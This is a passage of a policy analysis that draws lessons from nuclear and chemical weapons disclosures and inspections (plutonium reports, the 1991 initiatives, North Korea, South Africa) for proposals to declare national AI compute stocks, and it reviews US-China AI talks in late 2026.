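China reported 40.9 kilograms of civilian plutonium for the end of 2016 and then stopped reporting. Around that time it was starting to build fast reactors and a larger reprocessing plant, which would have made its later totals much more important to other governments. This is a strong example for critics of voluntary totals, because it shows that a state can stop reporting just as its figures begin to matter more.

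Japan's reports show a more ordinary weakness. Its figures for 2011 and 2012 left out about 640 kilograms of plutonium in unused fuel, which an operator had loaded into a reactor and later removed without running the reactor. Officials argued that fuel inside a reactor didn't belong in the reported category. Outside researchers noticed the omission. The material had been under IAEA safeguards throughout, so the dispute was about counting rules, not a hidden stock. Without the safeguards, foreign governments would have had to rely on Japan's word that nothing was hidden.

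### Promises without checks

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove the sea-based ones from its surface ships. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These presidential nuclear initiatives took thousands of warheads out of service, far faster than a treaty could have.

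The pledges on short-range warheads produced almost no information. Fetter notes that they were not legally binding and included no verification or transparency measures. Russia later reported its progress as percentages of a starting number it never gave, so outsiders couldn't calculate how many warheads it had cut. In 2004 a US official complained that Russia had not fully kept its word, and Moscow replied that it had made a gesture of goodwill and was under no obligation. No later agreement has limited short-range warheads.

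The case counts against the idea that goodwill leads to disclosure, but it also shows that rivals will sometimes match a bold first move within days. If Bush had announced figures as well as cuts, Gorbachev might have felt obliged to respond with figures.

### A sequence agreed in advance

Supporters of staged disclosure can point to chemical weapons. In Wyoming in September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data in two phases. At the end of that year they exchanged general data on the size and location of their stocks, and officials from each side then visited some of the other's facilities. In 1994 the United States and Russia moved on to detailed inventories and inspections.

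The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons to an international body and admit its inspectors. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, and in 2017 the inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of that stockpile.

Even this sequence didn't end in a complete declaration. US officials doubted Russia's detailed 1994 data, and Russia never declared the Novichok nerve agents, which the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had helped expose in 1992. Britain held Russia responsible for using one of them in Salisbury in 2018.

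### Inspectors in North Korea and South Africa

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its inspection agreement into force only in April 1992. The following month it sent the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. According to the declaration, North Korea had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors took samples and dated them by their americium content. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes whatever americium has built up, so the amount present shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Inspectors found signs of several separations over about three years, which meant that North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

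The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea called them military and refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor but postponed the question of past production, which inspectors never settled. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that October without mentioning the bombs. Inspectors found that the declared amount of enriched uranium seemed too small for the plant that had produced it. The operators handed over years of daily records. Inspectors used them to recalculate the plant's output and concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with it.

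In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs, and his government invited inspectors to visit any site they wished. The inspectors examined leftover bomb components and watched workers disable the shafts dug for nuclear tests. Officials had already destroyed many papers on weapons design and policy, but the production records survived, which mattered most for establishing how much nuclear material there had been.

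### What the deeper disclosures had in common

| Case | Legal duty | Inspection rights | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French warhead totals | No | No | More totals, then partial retreat; none from Russia or China |
| Civil plutonium reports, from 1997 | No | No, though some of the material was under other safeguards | The same form for over 25 years; China stopped |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | No | No | Large cuts, hardly any data |
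| Chemical weapons, from 1989 | Agreed phases, then a treaty | Yes | Detailed inventories and destruction, with an omission |
| North Korea, 1992 | Yes | Yes, until it refused | Exposure within months, then withdrawal |
| South Africa, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Full account of a weapons program |

Governments that had only volunteered a total could choose whether to disclose more, and usually didn't. When a treaty or agreed schedule had already fixed the next disclosure, stopping meant breaking a commitment. North Korea still stopped, but its breach was obvious to everyone.

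Inspection rights let inspectors question a declared figure. South Africa's declared stock of enriched uranium looked too low, so inspectors asked why and were given daily plant records. Nobody could do the same with the Russian percentages. Records also have to exist, and this may favor compute, because the manufacturer of a foreign-made chip holds records that the buying government can't destroy.

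Reciprocity worked best between near equals. China's officials still argue that their arsenal is too small to join reduction talks with the United States and Russia. AP puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the others. Beijing could make the same argument about AI chips, since Epoch AI credits Chinese companies with only about 5 percent of the world's computing power. But China already publishes a national compute figure and the United States does not, so this time an American total would be a response to China's disclosure.

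The governments' intentions probably explain more than any of these conditions. South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted to end its isolation, so it had little to lose from a full account. North Korea was trying to keep a program. Nearly all governments that declare AI compute will intend to keep buying chips, which makes them more like Washington and Moscow than Pretoria. On this record, the critics are right about voluntary totals, and the supporters have a case only where the parties agree on the later steps and their dates before anyone publishes the first figure.

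### How fast a first figure ages

Nuclear negotiators could wait for fuller disclosures because bomb material lasts. The main form of plutonium in bombs has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium that South Africa enriched around 1980 was still in its inventory when inspectors arrived.

Compute stocks change much faster. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. China's industry ministry reported that Chinese capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, to 2.8 times its earlier level. By then, the ministry's June 2025 figure would have understated Chinese capacity by almost two thirds.

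Frequent totals help only if they are counted the same way each time. Two Chinese bodies gave different figures for the end of June 2026, so growth over the next three months was either 19 percent or 8 percent, depending on which figure is used. If sustained for a year, 19 percent growth per quarter would double the stock, while 8 percent would increase it by little more than a third. A rival would learn almost nothing from these totals about whether China was speeding up.

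Suppose Country A's government declares 90,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027, its holding then grows 2.5-fold a year, and it keeps the hidden 10,000 running.

| January | Government holding | Bought since the first declaration | Hidden 10,000 as a share of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100,000 | 0 | 10 percent |
| 2028 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 4 percent |
| 2029 | 625,000 | 525,000 | 1.6 percent |
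| 2030 | 1,560,000 | 1,460,000 | 0.6 percent |

The last column gives some support to staged disclosure. If all the new chips are declared, the amount hidden at the start shrinks to less than one percent of the holding in three years. It may also disappear altogether, because chips don't last. Large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five to six years. That is an accounting estimate, and a navy could run an old chip for longer, but a chip hidden in 2027, unlike hidden plutonium, would be a poor asset by the mid-2030s.

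The third column supports the critics. Country A buys more compute in the first year than it held at the start, and if it declares only totals, no outsider will have traced any of those chips to a building. By January 2030 a full baseline would have to account for about 1.56 million H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. Newer chips are more powerful, so the number of physical chips would grow more slowly than total compute, but inspectors would still face many more sites, resellers and missing invoices.

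A later start also delays the date when a serial record becomes reliable. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, untracked chips shrink to a tenth of it about two and a half years after factories start recording. Starting in January 2030 instead of January 2027 would move that point from mid-2029 to mid-2032. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the wait would be almost six years, although the number of untracked chips would also grow less during any delay.

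A timetable borrowed from arms control would be far too slow for AI compute. More than four years passed between the two exchanges of chemical weapons data. In four years, a stock of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year becomes 39 times as large, so a second exchange would cover an almost entirely different set of chips. Yearly exchanges would suit compute better.

Governments could also keep a full baseline possible without agreeing on one yet. The countries that host chipmakers could require them to keep the serial numbers and first buyers of everything they ship. Inspectors would then have something like South Africa's plant records to work from, even if the declaring government had kept none. This wouldn't help with chips that a state's industry makes under that state's own rules, which are the harder problem in China's case.

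### Where governments stand in December 2026

US and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but there is no public record of them discussing compute declarations. They held the first round of a new AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

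After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical passages from the two announcements, and neither passage mentions chips or computing power.

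On 10 November, Bessent described the agenda more fully, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A testing method is easier to share than a compute inventory because it reveals little about a country's strength.

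Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for coordination on AI safety risks and for human control of the technology, but did not address US limits on chip exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the same article, the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, but its scope was still unclear, which is weaker than the September announcements.

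The most concrete result concerned military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding resembles the pledges of 1991 and 1992, but Bush and Gorbachev publicly listed the weapons they meant to withdraw.

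In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Now that New START has expired, the three governments have no working exchange of detailed nuclear data that could serve as a model for compute.

Chips came up that month as a trade dispute. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few.

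The US-China chip dispute makes an honest Chinese declaration harder to get. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027 and smuggle in another 7 percent. If any of that compute serves the Chinese state, declaring it would show US officials which contracts and routes to close. A national total would reveal less than a site list, though analysts could still compare it with known purchases.

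The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but neither government appeared to have published an account of it by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. Even exchanging only national totals would need a small institution, with officials on both sides who could agree on the unit, receive the figures on a fixed date and ask about a number that looked wrong.
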